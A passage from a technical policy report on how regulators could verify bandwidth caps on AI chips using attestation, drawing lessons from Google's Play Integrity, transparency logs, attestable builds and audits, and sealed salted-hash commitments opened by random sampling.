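Using a security version number to show compliance would work well only for a rule that never loosens. If the regulator cut the limit from 400 to 300 GB/s, the vendor could give compliant firmware a value of 2. If the regulator later allowed 500 GB/s, the vendor could not lower the value stored in the fuses, and a value of 3 would no longer imply a stricter limit than a value of 2. Two countries with different limits would need two counters. A list of certified builds can handle all of these changes, so the counter would be better kept for a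 narrower purpose, such as blocking builds whose cap someone has learned to bypass.

Control of the counter matters more than control of a list, because a mistake in the fuses is permanent. If the vendor alone assigned the values, it could assign a 1 to a build that had accidentally lost its cap. If a regulator alone could raise the minimum, it could stop chips from starting until the vendor released new firmware, and a foreign operator would have good reason not to buy the chips. Requiring signatures from both the vendor and the certifier would reduce both risks. The operator should also get enough notice to install a build that meets the new minimum before it takes effect.

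Urgent security patches need an exception. If the vendor released a fix before the certifier had tested its cap, a chip that enforced the governance minimum would refuse the fix. A safer design would let the chip run the fix and report a governance value of 0, which the regulator could accept alongside a provisional certificate. The vendor and the certifier could burn the fuse once certified firmware had been running without problems for a few months.

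## What vendor verdicts on phones show about certified properties

Android, which billions of people use, already has something close to property-based attestation. An app can check whether a phone is trustworthy by calling Google's Play Integrity API, which examines the phone and returns labels such as "meets device integrity" instead of the phone's exact software version. *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* (Elliott and Lynch, 2025) lists Uber, TikTok and Stripe among the companies that use the service. The service has already run into two problems that a chip regulator could also face. Google changed the meaning of the labels in 2025, and developers of an alternative operating system say that Google withholds the labels unfairly.

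### From signals to labels

An app typically requests a verdict before a sensitive action, such as a money transfer. It supplies a nonce or a hash of the request, and the phone sends Google signals about its hardware and software. Google evaluates the signals and returns a signed verdict, which the app passes to its own server. The server checks that the verdict is recent and matches the request, then decides what to do. The app's developer is the relying party, and Google fills most of the other roles by supplying the phones' attestation keys, certifying their operating systems and translating the evidence into labels.

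Google's *Integrity verdicts* defines three main labels for phones. Apps get the device label by default and can opt in to the other two. The device label requires a locked bootloader, which lets a phone start only an operating system with an accepted signature.

| Label | Meaning before the 2025 change | Meaning now, on Android 13 and later |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | The phone passes basic checks, but may run an unrecognised system | The phone has an attestation key that traces back to Google; it may run any system |
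| Device | The phone passes system checks and meets Android's compatibility requirements | Hardware-backed proof shows a locked bootloader and a certified manufacturer's system |
| Strong | Hardware-backed proof shows that the phone started up intact | The phone meets the device label and has had security updates to every part of its system within the last year |

The labels leave out the exact build of the operating system, the date of its last security update and the key that signed it. An app that receives the strong label can't tell whether the owner updated the phone last week or eleven months ago. It can opt in to learn the general Android version, such as 13. If the phone gets no label, the app receives a blank, which could mean someone has attacked the phone, the owner has modified it, or the app is running on a simulated phone. A failed property report from the invented fleet would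 be ambiguous in the same way.

Hiding the version doesn't make a phone anonymous. A feature still under test lets an app store three yes-or-no values for a phone and read them back even after the owner resets it.

### The 2025 change

Google announced the new definitions on 3 December 2024. Elliott (2024) explained in *Making the Play Integrity API faster, more resilient, and more private* that hardware-backed signals would make the verdicts harder to fake and reduce the signals Google had to collect by about 90%. Apps that started using the service after that date got the new verdicts immediately. Apps already using it could opt in or wait for Google to switch them automatically in May 2025. Until then, two apps on the same phone could receive different verdicts under the same label names.

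The device label changed little in practice. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* estimates that about 0.4% of responses were affected, because the service already used hardware-backed signals on most of these phones. The strong label changed much more, and Google estimated that apps would receive it about 14.5% less often. If $t$ is the time of the check and $t_{\text{patch}}$ is the date of the oldest of the phone's latest security updates, the new rule is

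$$\text{strong} = \text{device} \wedge (t - t_{\text{patch}} \le 1\ \text{year})$$

A phone can now lose the label just because time has passed. The old rule still applies to Android 12 and earlier, so a phone on Android 12 last updated three years ago can earn the strong label, while one on Android 13 last updated 13 months ago can't. Google advises apps to check the Android version as well, and it published code for developers who wanted to keep the old meaning. It also warned that the one-year condition might change again.

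Verdicts under the new rules are probably better evidence of security. But the labels kept their names, and Google's documented format has no field for the definition's version. A developer reading an old verdict would have to infer its meaning from the date, the phone's Android version and, for the transition period, whether the app had opted in.

Some relying parties used the notice well. *Updating our Google Play Integrity API settings*, from the location-based game Ingress, told players that the game would opt in on 24 February 2025 and check for the basic label and the Android version. Other relying parties may have missed the notice. Veridium's *Device Integrity*, documentation for an identity-checking product, recommends the device label but gives its old definition.

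Google also changes verdicts for particular phones without such notice, for example when it finds signs of a compromised key. If hardware-backed signals are unavailable, it can issue a temporary verdict using other signals. This keeps honest users from losing access during a fault, but it means the same label can be based on weaker evidence.

The translator in the invented fleet could make a similar change by adding a minimum SVN of 4 to the property without renaming it. Chips on builds A and B would then start to fail, and a regulator who saw only the result might think their operator had removed the cap.

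### The dispute over GrapheneOS

GrapheneOS, a version of Android hardened against attack, can't earn the device or strong label because it isn't a certified manufacturer's system, so its users lose access to apps that require either one. Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026) reports that the Android app for the European Union's Digital Identity Wallet enforces Play Integrity, and that users asked its developers to remove the requirement. *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration* makes a similar objection about the EU's age-verification software.

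According to GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide*, the system preserves Android's protections for apps and adds to them, and is excluded only because it doesn't license Google's apps. Google argues that it can't vouch for a system it hasn't certified. *Loss of popular 2FA tool puts security-minded GrapheneOS in a paradox* (2024), an Ars Technica report, quotes Shawn Willden, the technical lead for Android's hardware-backed security: "If it's not an official OS, we have to assume it's bad." He added that Google didn't want to punish users of other systems, but that Play Integrity couldn't detect whether a custom system undermined Android's security. Google also points out that its service doesn't block anyone, since each developer decides how to use the verdict.

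Willden's argument is convincing for a system that nobody has examined, but weaker for one that Google or an outside laboratory could examine. Google's definition of a certified device also goes beyond security. The device must pass hundreds of compatibility tests, follow Android's security model, and have shipped with Google's own anti-malware software. A secure system without that software would still fail, which resembles Sadeghi and Stüble's 2004 warning that large vendors could use attestation to keep rivals out.

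Developers can avoid the problem by reading the phone's hardware-signed report directly. It contains the date of the last security update and a fingerprint of the key that signed the operating system. GrapheneOS publishes 21 of these fingerprints, one for each phone model it supports, and a developer can add them to a list of accepted systems. GrapheneOS said in a comment on LWN, a Linux news site, that the Swiss finance apps Yuh and Swissquote had added support this way. Since the fingerprint identifies a key and not a build, ordinary updates don't make the list out of date. However, the developer has to trust GrapheneOS not to sign a faulty build, and the report reveals more about the phone than Google's labels do.

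### Action by competition authorities

Competition authorities have taken several actions against Google, but by December 2026 none of the main ones was aimed at Play Integrity.

The Turkish Competition Authority's *Investigation Launched on the Economic Unity Composed of Alphabet Inc* (2026) is the most relevant case. It covers agreements that stop manufacturers who license Android from using other systems based on its open-source code, as well as Google's new programme for verifying app developers. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority's *Google's mobile platform* records that the regulator gave Google "strategic market status" in October 2025, which allows closer regulation. The commitments Google offered in 2026 concern app review, app ranking and the use of data.

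In July 2026, the European Commission (2026) ordered Google to give rival AI assistants equal access to Android features and to share search data. *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission also fined Google that month for favouring its own search results and restricting developers on its app store. In *I complained to the European Comission Digital Markets Act Team*, a user of GrapheneOS's forum posted the Commission's reply to their complaint about Play Integrity. The Commission promised to take the complaint into account but announced no action.

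GrapheneOS alleged in November 2026 that Google was threatening phone makers that might work with it (Simons, 2026, *GrapheneOS claims Google is now waging war against it*). The project also wants to speak to the US Department of Justice, according to Rudra (2026) in *GrapheneOS Accuses Google of Kneecapping Android Partners With Pixel Exclusives*.

### Leaked attestation keys

Google's labels depend on the secrecy of the phones' attestation keys. Barnes and Willden (2019), in *Trust but verify attestation with revocation*, explain that manufacturers had to install a "batch" key from Google in each phone that shipped with Android 8 or later. Many phones share a batch key, so a leak from one affects the rest. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* warns that leaked keys can make some devices' attestations look valid until revocation takes effect. XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will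 be mandated in Android 13* notes that revocation could also cut innocent owners off from services that need attestation.

Google publishes a list of revoked keys and adjusts its verdicts when it finds evidence of a leak. It has also introduced remote provisioning, which lets phones obtain fresh certificates online, so a stolen certificate is useful for less time and Google can replace it more easily.

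In 2026 Google also replaced the root certificate, from which a verifier traces all the others. According to Bayton's *Key attestation root certificate change*, any verifier that had not added the new root by 10 April would reject most modern Android devices. Developers who used Play Integrity didn't have to change anything, which is an advantage of relying on a translator. Many older phones will keep their factory keys and the old root indefinitely, so the original weakness will remain as long as those phones are in use.

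A chip vendor should therefore give each chip its own key, so that revoking one doesn't affect the others. A regulator could also record each chip's key when the operator installs the chip, and accept later reports from that chip only if they are signed with the same key. An attacker then couldn't use a key stolen from another chip to impersonate a registered one. GrapheneOS recommends a similar method, called pinning, for phones.

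### Apple's App Attest

Apple's equivalent, App Attest, supports a narrower claim. *I-HITL* (2026), a paper on keeping humans in control of automated systems, explains that Apple signs a statement that a request comes from a genuine copy of an app on a genuine Apple device. The statement doesn't cover the operating system's integrity, so the developer has to assume that the owner hasn't jailbroken the device.

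*Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) points out that both companies' services measure software when it loads but don't check its later behaviour. For a bandwidth cap, a lock that lasts until the next reset would solve this problem by preventing the cap from changing after it is checked.

### What a chip scheme should do differently

A property result for a chip should identify the definition behind it. The translator could sign "bandwidth cap, definition 2" and a hash of the definition's full text, instead of just "cap enabled". A regulator could then interpret the result years later, and a verifier that supported only definition 1 would reject the result instead of applying the wrong definition.

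Five months' notice may be too short for chips. After a change, the vendor might have to write new firmware, which the certifier would then have to examine and the operator install. The Caliptra review alone took 58 days. During the notice period, the translator could report results under both the old and new definitions. Google similarly advises developers to collect verdicts for a while before enforcing them. The response to a leaked key can't wait that long, but the translator should at least report to the regulator that the key caused the failure.

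Operators also need a way to appeal. Android owners can repair a phone's certification in the Play Store's settings, and developers can report a wrong verdict to Google. These options help people whose phones should qualify under the existing rules, but GrapheneOS objects to the rules themselves. A chip operator might need to appeal a verdict because a memory repair changed a chip's measurements, or to challenge the definition because it excludes a build that enforces the cap in an unusual way. Someone other than the translator should decide the appeal, and the operator should be able to keep using the chips in the meantime unless there is evidence of tampering.

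A second translator would give operators an alternative and help the regulator catch mistakes. If two translators read the same signed report and disagree, the regulator knows at least one of them is wrong. But they should not both copy the vendor's list of approved firmware, or they will repeat its errors. Adding another gatekeeper also may not satisfy the firms it excludes. PiunikaWeb's *GrapheneOS calls on privacy focused app developers to boycott European Unified Attestation* (2026) reports that GrapheneOS considers Unified Attestation, a European alternative to Play Integrity, no better than Play Integrity itself. For chips, the regulator should publish the criteria and let any competent translator apply them.

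### Where the comparison breaks down

Google has to make automatic decisions about billions of phones from many manufacturers. AI chips are far fewer and come from a handful of vendors, so a regulator could keep a register of keys, investigate individual failures and hear appeals. It would also find it easier to keep relying parties up to date, since it might be the only relying party.

Mistakes about chips do more harm, however. Someone whose phone fails a check may be able to use a website or another phone, while an operator with 100,000 failing chips could lose its main business. A false pass is also more serious. Elliott and Lynch report that apps using Play Integrity features have 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps. Those apps may differ in other ways, but even if the service caused the whole reduction, a check that works well enough to limit fraud could still miss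 the one data centre that a regulator most needs to find. Chip operators also have more money to spend on defeating the checks than most phone owners do.

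## Auditing the certifiers and the services that translate measurements

Google gave app developers about five months' notice before it changed its labels. A service that translates AI chips' measurements could change its answers without notice, and a regulator that receives only "cap enabled" would have little to check them against. The regulator would find it equally hard to notice that a certificate had been wrong from the start.

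### Five ways translation can fail

| Failure | Example in the invented fleet | Trace it leaves | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong certificate | The certifier approves build F, which has no cap | A signed certificate containing build F's hash | Anyone who can read the certificate and test a chip with that build |
| Secret extra entry | The translator also accepts a private, uncapped build | An entry in the translator's list with no matching certificate | The translator's staff, or an auditor who inspects the list |
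| Outdated list | The certifier withdraws build C, but the translator still accepts it | A passing result dated after the withdrawal | The operator, which knows the version |
| Different answer for one customer | The translator passes build F for one operator and fails it for the rest | Two signed results that conflict | Someone who can compare both customers' reports and results |
| Definition changed without notice | "Cap enabled" comes to mean 500 GB/s | Builds that used to fail now pass | Operators whose results change |

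The operator is often the only outsider that could spot an error, because it knows both the exact version and the result. It will complain if a compliant chip fails, but it has little reason to report an uncapped chip that passes, so a regulator that relied on complaints would hear mostly about the less dangerous errors.

### Public logs of certificates

A transparency log is a public record that its operator is supposed only to add to, and readers can detect if the operator alters or deletes an old entry. Web browsers already rely on such logs for the certificates that identify websites. *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, by Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, reports that these logs have recorded more than 10 billion certificates and that issuers that broke the industry's rules have lost their trusted status.

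In 2023 they proposed a code transparency service, which does the same for software that runs in TEEs. A software author, builder or reviewer signs a claim, such as "this hash is version 5 of our server", and submits it. The service checks the claim against its published policy, adds it to the log and returns a receipt. Users' devices refuse to send data to a server unless its attested hash comes with a claim and a receipt. If the software later turns out to be malicious, the signed claim shows auditors who vouched for it.

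The receipt relies on a tree of hashes. Suppose the log held only the certificates for builds A to D, with hashes $\ell_A$ to $\ell_D$. The service would hash them in pairs, hash the two results together, and sign the final value, called the root:

$$R = h\big(h(\ell_A \,\|\, \ell_B)\ \|\ h(\ell_C \,\|\, \ell_D)\big)$$

The receipt for build C's certificate contains $\ell_D$, $h(\ell_A \,\|\, \ell_B)$ and the signed root $R$. Anyone can hash the certificate, combine the hash with the first two values and check that the result is $R$. In a log with a million entries, each receipt needs only 20 hashes.

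A receipt can also show that a claim was still the latest of its kind when the service issued the receipt. If a regulator accepted only receipts less than a day old, a translator could not keep citing an outdated list for more than a day.

In property-based attestation, a receipt for build C's certificate would reveal that the chip runs build C. The certifier could avoid this by logging its whole list of approved configurations in one entry with the full text of the property. The translator would attach the receipt for that entry to every passing result, whichever build the chip ran. Outsiders could then test the listed builds, and nobody could change the definition without leaving a dated record. However, this approach would give up the secrecy that Sadeghi and Stüble proposed as a protection against discrimination.

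A log makes misconduct easier to prove, but someone still has to read it. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) cites notable vulnerabilities in open-source software as evidence that transparency alone doesn't make code secure.

The log's operator could also cheat by showing the regulator one version of the log and everyone else another. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) relies on independent witnesses who track whether the log stays consistent. *Pirateship* (2026) points out that existing code transparency services run on several TEEs, but an attacker who compromises just one can break the log's integrity. In its design, every machine checks each claim itself before voting to accept it. A regulator wouldn't have to invent its own format, because the IETF published a general standard for such services in June 2026,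 *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues).

### Translators that outsiders can rebuild

A log can't show that the translator used the list it cites. A dishonest translator could secretly add an entry and still attach the public receipt. To rule this out, the translator can run in a TEE and attest its own code. NVIDIA describes its Remote Attestation Service as running in a secure, attested enclave. This attestation helps an outsider only if they can obtain the enclave's signed report and match its measurement to source code they have read. Matching the two requires a reproducible build, in which the same source code and tools always produce an identical file.

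Few TEE programs have a reproducible build. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 deployments and found that 88 lacked public source code, a reference measurement or both. Of the other 27, they reproduced seven from public documentation and three more with unpublished information from the developers. The remaining 105 (91%) were not reproducible. Common technical causes included timestamps compiled into the program, which are easy to fix. But ten of the 12 developers they interviewed said they didn't prioritise reproducibility or hadn't considered it.

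A translator should be an easier case than most, because it mainly checks signatures and looks up hashes in a list. *Bitwise-Reproducible Kernel Builds for the WhatsApp TEE* (Lilly, 2026) describes a harder case, a proof of concept at Meta for rebuilding an entire Linux kernel byte for byte.

The translator's measurement also has to cover everything that affects its answers. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) says gaps in measurement are perhaps the most likely way for such systems to fail, and notes that an outside audit of WhatsApp's design stressed the same problem. If a translator read its list from an unmeasured file, someone could add build F without changing the measurement. The safest design is probably a program that accepts only a list with the certifier's signature and a recent receipt from the log.

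### Two translators on the same evidence

The regulator could have a second translator, with its own list, evaluate the same signed report. The chip does no extra work, because both translators can check the same signature and nonce. Comparing their answers would catch an outdated list at one translator or a special answer for one customer.

However, a second company would then learn the exact version on every chip. The operator could limit this by sending that company a random 1% of reports, which would still reveal any error that affected a large part of the fleet. If both translators ran in TEEs, they could also check each other's code before sharing a report. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) demonstrates this on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, where two programs obtain each other's expected measurements without a trusted third party.

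### Test submissions with known answers

A regulator with a few chips of its own could submit reports for which it already knows the right answer. A chip running build C should pass, while one running build F, or build E with the setting unlocked, should fail. After the certifier withdraws a build, a chip still running it should start to fail by the deadline. If the translator treats all customers alike, one test of each configuration is enough to find an error in how it handles that configuration.

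Each report identifies the chip that signed it, so a dishonest translator could recognise the regulator's chips, much as Volkswagen's software recognised the official emissions test. The regulator could reduce this risk by choosing chips from operators' fleets at short notice and installing the test firmware on them. Even so, tests can't find a secret entry for firmware that only a cheating operator has, because the regulator has no copy to install. Finding that entry requires inspecting the translator's code and list.

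### Re-examining a random sample

An auditor could also pick some of the translator's past results at random, obtain the signed reports behind them and translate those reports again. Gloria Z describes a similar check on AI workloads, in which the operator commits to its records before the auditor chooses which ones to examine. The order matters because an operator that knew the selection in advance could prepare honest records for only those cases.

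If a fraction $f$ of the results are wrong, a random sample of $n$ results includes at least one of them with probability of about

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If 1,000 of the hypothetical fleet's 100,000 results were wrong, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only ten were wrong, the same sample would have a 3% chance of including one, and the auditor would have to check about 26,000 results to reach 95%. Sampling is therefore likely to catch widespread errors but could easily miss a few results falsified as a favour.

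Certificates need re-examination too. If a second laboratory re-examined one of the fleet's five certificates at random each quarter, any given certificate would have a 59% chance of being checked within a year. Since a single certificate can cover 30,000 chips, re-examining all five every year may be worth the cost.

### Attestable builds

Even an honest certifier that reads source code may approve something different from what the vendor ships. In 2020, attackers compromised a build server at the software company SolarWinds and added malicious code to its network management product. The source code repository was unchanged, so a review of it would not have found the malicious code.

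Reproducible builds can detect this kind of attack, but they are hard to achieve. The Linux distribution Debian needed twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. Firmware can be especially hard to reproduce because an image may contain a signed boot loader, and typical signature methods use a random number that makes each build different. Customers also can't repeat a build if the vendor keeps the source code secret.

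Hugenroth and colleagues designed attestable builds for such cases. The verifier doesn't repeat the build and instead checks signed evidence of how it happened:

1. A server starts a fresh TEE from a public image that includes the compiler.
2. A monitoring program inside the TEE opens a sandbox, which keeps the build separate from the monitor.
3. The sandbox downloads the source code and build instructions, and passes their hash to the monitor.
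4. The build runs. From this point on, the monitor treats the sandbox as untrusted and accepts no new source hash.
5. The sandbox passes the monitor the hash of the finished program.
6. The hardware signs the measurement of the public image together with both hashes, and the server publishes this evidence in a transparency log.

The sandbox is necessary because the TEE measures its software only at start-up. Without it, a malicious build script could take over the monitor and replace the source hash with the hash of harmless code.

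The prototype runs on Nitro Enclaves and works with GitHub Actions, a popular build service. Hugenroth and colleagues used it to build the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler, and nine small programs, including five packages that Debian had not managed to make reproducible. Together, the builds took 82 minutes in a sandbox on an ordinary server, 94 minutes in the enclave, and 134 minutes with a more secure sandbox. Starting the enclave added about 42 seconds per build. These delays would be trivial for a firmware release.

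Hugenroth and colleagues also modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a tool for verifying security protocols, and found no way for an attacker to alter the source code or the finished program without detection. The model assumes that the TEE and the log are trustworthy, so the verifier has to trust the company that makes the TEE. If the build is also reproducible, the vendor can run it on three companies' hardware and compare the results, so the verifier needs only one of the three to be honest. The public image must itself be built, and they recommend making the first one reproducible. *Kettle* (2026), a later system of the same kind, makes its own releases reproducible.

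### Attestable audit

An attestable build shows which source code produced a program, but not whether the code does what the regulator requires. Attestable audit, Imamura's October 2026 scheme for auditing secret source code, adds evidence about the code by pairing an attestable builder with an auditor that also runs in a TEE. The builder's signed report covers

$$d_{\text{build}} = (h_S,\ h_{\text{conf}},\ m_B)$$

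Here $h_S$ is the hash of the source code, $h_{\text{conf}}$ is the hash of the build configuration (such as compiler options), and $m_B$ is the measurement that a device running the finished program should report. The auditor runs one or more tools on the same source code, and its signed report covers

$$d_{\text{audit}} = (h_S,\ h_{\text{conf}},\ h_{\text{aux}},\ \text{audit configuration},\ \text{verdict})$$

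The audit configuration is public and sets out the rules and limits for each tool. The value $h_{\text{aux}}$ is the hash of any private supporting material, such as a formal proof.

The verifier attests the device in the usual way and obtains its measurement $m$. It then checks the signatures on the builder's and auditor's reports, and uses public releases to confirm that the builder and auditor are the programs it expects. Finally, it checks that $m = m_B$ and that $h_S$ and $h_{\text{conf}}$ are the same in both reports.

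Suppose the vendor of the invented fleet submitted build C's source code for audit but shipped build F. The chips would report build F's measurement, which would not match $m_B$. If the vendor built from one set of source files and submitted another for audit, the source hashes would differ. Comparing the configurations would catch a vendor that used a compiler option to leave the cap out of the finished firmware even though the source code contains it.

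The vendor can reuse the two reports for every device that runs the program. The device itself doesn't need a TEE, as long as it can sign its measurements.

### What the prototype did

Imamura's prototype covers one part of this design. It runs in an Intel SGX enclave on a virtual machine in Microsoft's cloud, using Gramine, software that lets ordinary programs run inside SGX. It checks a Python script's syntax and scans the script with Bandit, a tool that looks for common security faults. It then puts the verdicts and the script's hash in a small file, and SGX signs a hash of that file.

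The prototype did not include an attestable build or link an audit to a running program. Its signed file also omits the build and audit configurations, which the full design needs to prevent the vendor from mixing evidence. Imamura did not try compiled code, firmware, formal proofs, automated attempts to crash a program, or code review by an AI model, and gives no timings. The experiment shows that an enclave can produce a signed audit result for a script. Hugenroth and colleagues have separately shown that attestable builds work, but the rest of the scheme has been argued for only on paper.

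A scheme with almost the same name, *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), tests AI models instead of source code. The researchers ran safety and accuracy benchmarks on a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B inside a Nitro Enclave. Running the model cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave, and $0.12 on a GPU. An attestable audit that used an AI model to review firmware would probably need a GPU with its own TEE features to keep the cost down, and Imamura assumes such a GPU.

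### Limits of the verdict

Imamura wants the relying party to prescribe the audits, so that the vendor can't show only the favourable ones. For randomised tools, such as those that try random inputs, the regulator could also choose the random seed after the vendor has committed to a source hash. Otherwise, the vendor could repeat a prescribed audit until it passed.

The builder and auditor must be open to inspection, because a malicious compiler or scanner would produce false evidence with a genuine signature. Imamura requires either a reproducible build from public source code or a public copy of the finished tool. The public copy lets the verifier compute the expected measurement, but it is a much weaker safeguard because a backdoor in a compiler is hard to find without the source code.

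A verdict is only as good as the audit behind it, and Imamura leaves the relying party to judge how good it is. Even if Bandit could read firmware, a clean result from it would be no evidence that the firmware enforces a bandwidth cap.

### Could it work for GPU firmware?

The scheme suits GPU firmware in some respects. The vendor wouldn't have to show its proprietary code to the regulator, and NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs already sign measurements that a verifier could compare with $m_B$. Hugenroth and colleagues consider audited but closed-source firmware a particularly important use for attestable builds.

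The vendor would first have to move its firmware build into a TEE and open its build tools to inspection, though some of those tools may be as secret as the firmware. The builder would also have to calculate the exact measurement that the GPU will report, so the vendor would have to disclose how the GPU computes it. If that measurement covers the vendor's signature, the signing would have to happen during the attested build, but many companies keep their signing keys in separate hardware.

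Some relevant facts aren't in the source code. Imamura notes that an audit of a program doesn't cover libraries the program loads at runtime. Similarly, an audit of build E's source code could not show whether an operator had locked the setting, so the chip would still have to report that.

The larger limitation is that software in a TEE can't measure traffic on a physical link. An attestable audit could check a proof that the firmware never sets a rate above 400 GB/s, and the vendor could keep both the proof and the code private. A laboratory would still have to confirm that the hardware stays within that limit. It could sign its measurements and add them to a public log. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest something similar for source code, with log entries in which auditors vouch that a version meets a regulator's published standard.

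An attestable audit could therefore replace part of the certifier's source review but not the link test. It would probably be most useful for updates, because the vendor could rerun the prescribed audit on every release without giving a laboratory its source code each time. Until someone has tried this on compiled firmware, a regulator should treat the audit's verdict as supporting evidence for a certificate, not a substitute for one.

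### Who should host the audit

Physical attacks have extracted attestation keys from current TEEs, so Imamura wants a neutral party to host the builder and auditor. Imamura suggests cloud providers because they tightly control access to their data centres. But for AI chips, a cloud provider may not be neutral, since the largest ones operate many of the chips that a regulator would want to check and could benefit if a cap didn't work. A provider with no stake in the chips being checked, or an accredited laboratory, would be a better host.

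The maker of the host's processor matters too. Gloria Z points out that anyone able to certify a TEE's key could produce valid reports for any measurement without having the chip. AMD makes both AI chips and processors with TEEs, so a regulator should ask that audits of AMD's GPU firmware be run on another company's processors.

Rival states could each run the audit on hardware they trust and accept a build only if it passed both audits. Schnabl and colleagues warn that using several TEEs this way makes the result harder to forge but the secrets easier to steal, because breaking one TEE is enough to leak them. The vendor would also have to send its source code to both countries, and might reasonably refuse.

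## Sealed records of exact measurements that can be opened in a dispute

A regulator that receives only "cap enabled" doesn't have the signed reports an auditor needs to re-examine old results. A sealed record keeps that evidence available without disclosing it in advance. Each report contains the property and a commitment to the chip's exact measurements. The regulator stores the commitment, and the measurements stay hidden unless a dispute or spot check gives someone the right to see them.

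The idea predates the 2004 paper on property-based attestation, in which Sadeghi and Stüble describe an earlier proposal by Kursawe and Stüble. In that proposal, the security chip encrypts its configuration under a trusted third party's public key and signs the result. If a customer later accused a bank, a court or the chip's manufacturer could decrypt the configuration and check whether the customer had been running the right banking software. Until then, the bank couldn't tell whether the customer's computer had the required property. Sadeghi and Stüble therefore replaced the decryption with a proof that the hidden configuration is on a certified list.

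A regulator can use the proof, or a translator's result, to get an answer at the time, and the sealed record to check that answer later.

### Why a plain hash gives the version away

The simplest commitment would be a hash of the chip's configuration, but the regulator could identify the configuration by hashing all seven possibilities in the invented fleet, counting build E twice because its setting can be locked or unlocked, and checking which hash matches. OpenWallet Foundation's *Selective Disclosure Mechanics* similarly warns that someone who knows an age is between 18 and 100 can find it from its hash in at most 83 guesses. Encryption has the same weakness if the same input always gives the same output, because anyone can encrypt each candidate under the third party's public key and compare the results with the sealed record.

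The remedy is to add a random value, called a salt. If $m$ is the chip's configuration and $s$ is a random 256-bit salt, the commitment is

$$c = h(s \,\|\, m)$$

To open the commitment, the operator reveals $s$ and $m$, and the regulator recomputes the hash. The commitment has to be hiding and binding. Hiding means $c$ doesn't help anyone find $m$ without the salt. A regulator that suspected build C would have to try up to $2^{256}$ salts to confirm it. Binding means the operator can't open $c$ to a different configuration. To do that, it would have to find two inputs with the same hash, which would take about $2^{128}$ attempts with a 256-bit hash. Unlike Pedersen commitments, salted hashes should stay binding even against a quantum computer.

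Each report needs a fresh salt. If a chip reused one, identical commitments on two days would show that its firmware hadn't changed, and opening one record would expose the others.

IETF's *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* already provides a standard format for this. An issuer signs a list of salted hashes, one for each claim, and the holder reveals the salt, name and value of whichever claims it chooses. In one example, a person discloses the country and region of an address but not the street. NVIDIA could sign a token that contains its attestation result in readable form and the driver and VBIOS versions as salted hashes. A recipient could then no longer work out the versions by guessing the other fields. The standard forbids hiding anything a recipient needs to check the token, so the nonce and the chip's identity would probably have to stay readable. *Selective Disclosure CBOR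 Web Tokens (SD-CWT)* (Prorock, Steele and colleagues, 2026) is a draft version for a more compact token format.

### Why the chip has to sign the commitment

An operator that made the commitment by itself could seal build C's measurements for a chip running build F. If it opened the commitment correctly years later, the regulator could confirm only that the operator hadn't changed the measurements since sealing them, not that they matched what the chip had been running.

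The chip should therefore compute $c$ from its own measurements, sign it together with the regulator's nonce, and give the salt to the operator's server. As with the membership proofs, the vendor would have to add a new signing command.

On existing chips, the operator could instead seal the chip's ordinary signed report. Once the operator opened the record, the regulator could check the chip's signature on the measurements and nonce, which the operator could not have forged. But until then, nobody could tell whether the record contained a genuine report or random data. A translator that reads the full report could solve this by making the commitment itself and signing it together with the property result.

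### One hash tree a day

If every chip in the hypothetical fleet sends one 32-byte commitment a day, the regulator receives 3.2 megabytes daily and could store all of it. A hash tree, like the ones in certificate logs, reduces each day's commitments to a single 32-byte root, which is easier to publish in a log, deposit with a court or send to another government.

The operator gives each chip a fixed position in the tree. Sixteen levels would have room for only 65,536 chips, so the tree needs 17, which gives it 131,072 positions. The operator fills the 31,072 spare positions with random values. To open one chip's record, it supplies the salt, the measurements, the chip's signature and one neighbouring hash from each level:

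$$17 \times 32 \text{ bytes} = 544 \text{ bytes}$$

The regulator checks these against that day's root, as it would check a receipt from a log. A year of roots takes up less than 12 kilobytes. The operator must keep the records themselves, but at one kilobyte each they would take up only about 37 gigabytes a year.

Opening one record reveals almost nothing about the other chips. Only one of the 17 hashes comes from a single chip, and that chip's salt hides its build.

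Fixed positions also make missing reports visible. A chip that didn't report on Tuesday still has a position in Tuesday's tree, but the operator can't produce a signed record for it.

### Opening records at random

A regulator that waited for disputes would open records only when somebody already had a suspicion. It can also open some at random. A chip is out of line if its record contradicts its property result or the operator can't open the record. The odds are the same as for an auditor sampling a translator's past results, so if 1% of the chips are out of line, 300 openings have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Repeated rounds help if the same number of chips stays out of line:

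| Chips out of line, of 100,000 | Chance of finding one in a round of 300 | Chance over 12 monthly rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 26% | 97% |
| 10 | 3% | 30% |

An operator that removed the cap from 100 chips for a week would probably escape detection, but one that did so for a year probably wouldn't.

The operator has to publish the root before anyone knows which records the regulator will open. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking AI training, the company likewise posts its commitments before a random draw decides which parts of the training to verify.

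The draw also needs randomness that the operator can't influence. If a formula picked the 300 records from the root alone, an operator with 1,000 bad chips could change a random value in a spare position, recompute the root and repeat until the draw missed all 1,000. That would take about 20 attempts on average. A public random number that appears after the root prevents this. In *Verification Without a Treaty*, a report for the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, Patton and Podvig (2025) suggest public random numbers for a similar purpose. A state that had promised to limit its silo-based missiles would periodically use the numbers to select some silos and show, under satellite observation, that they were empty.

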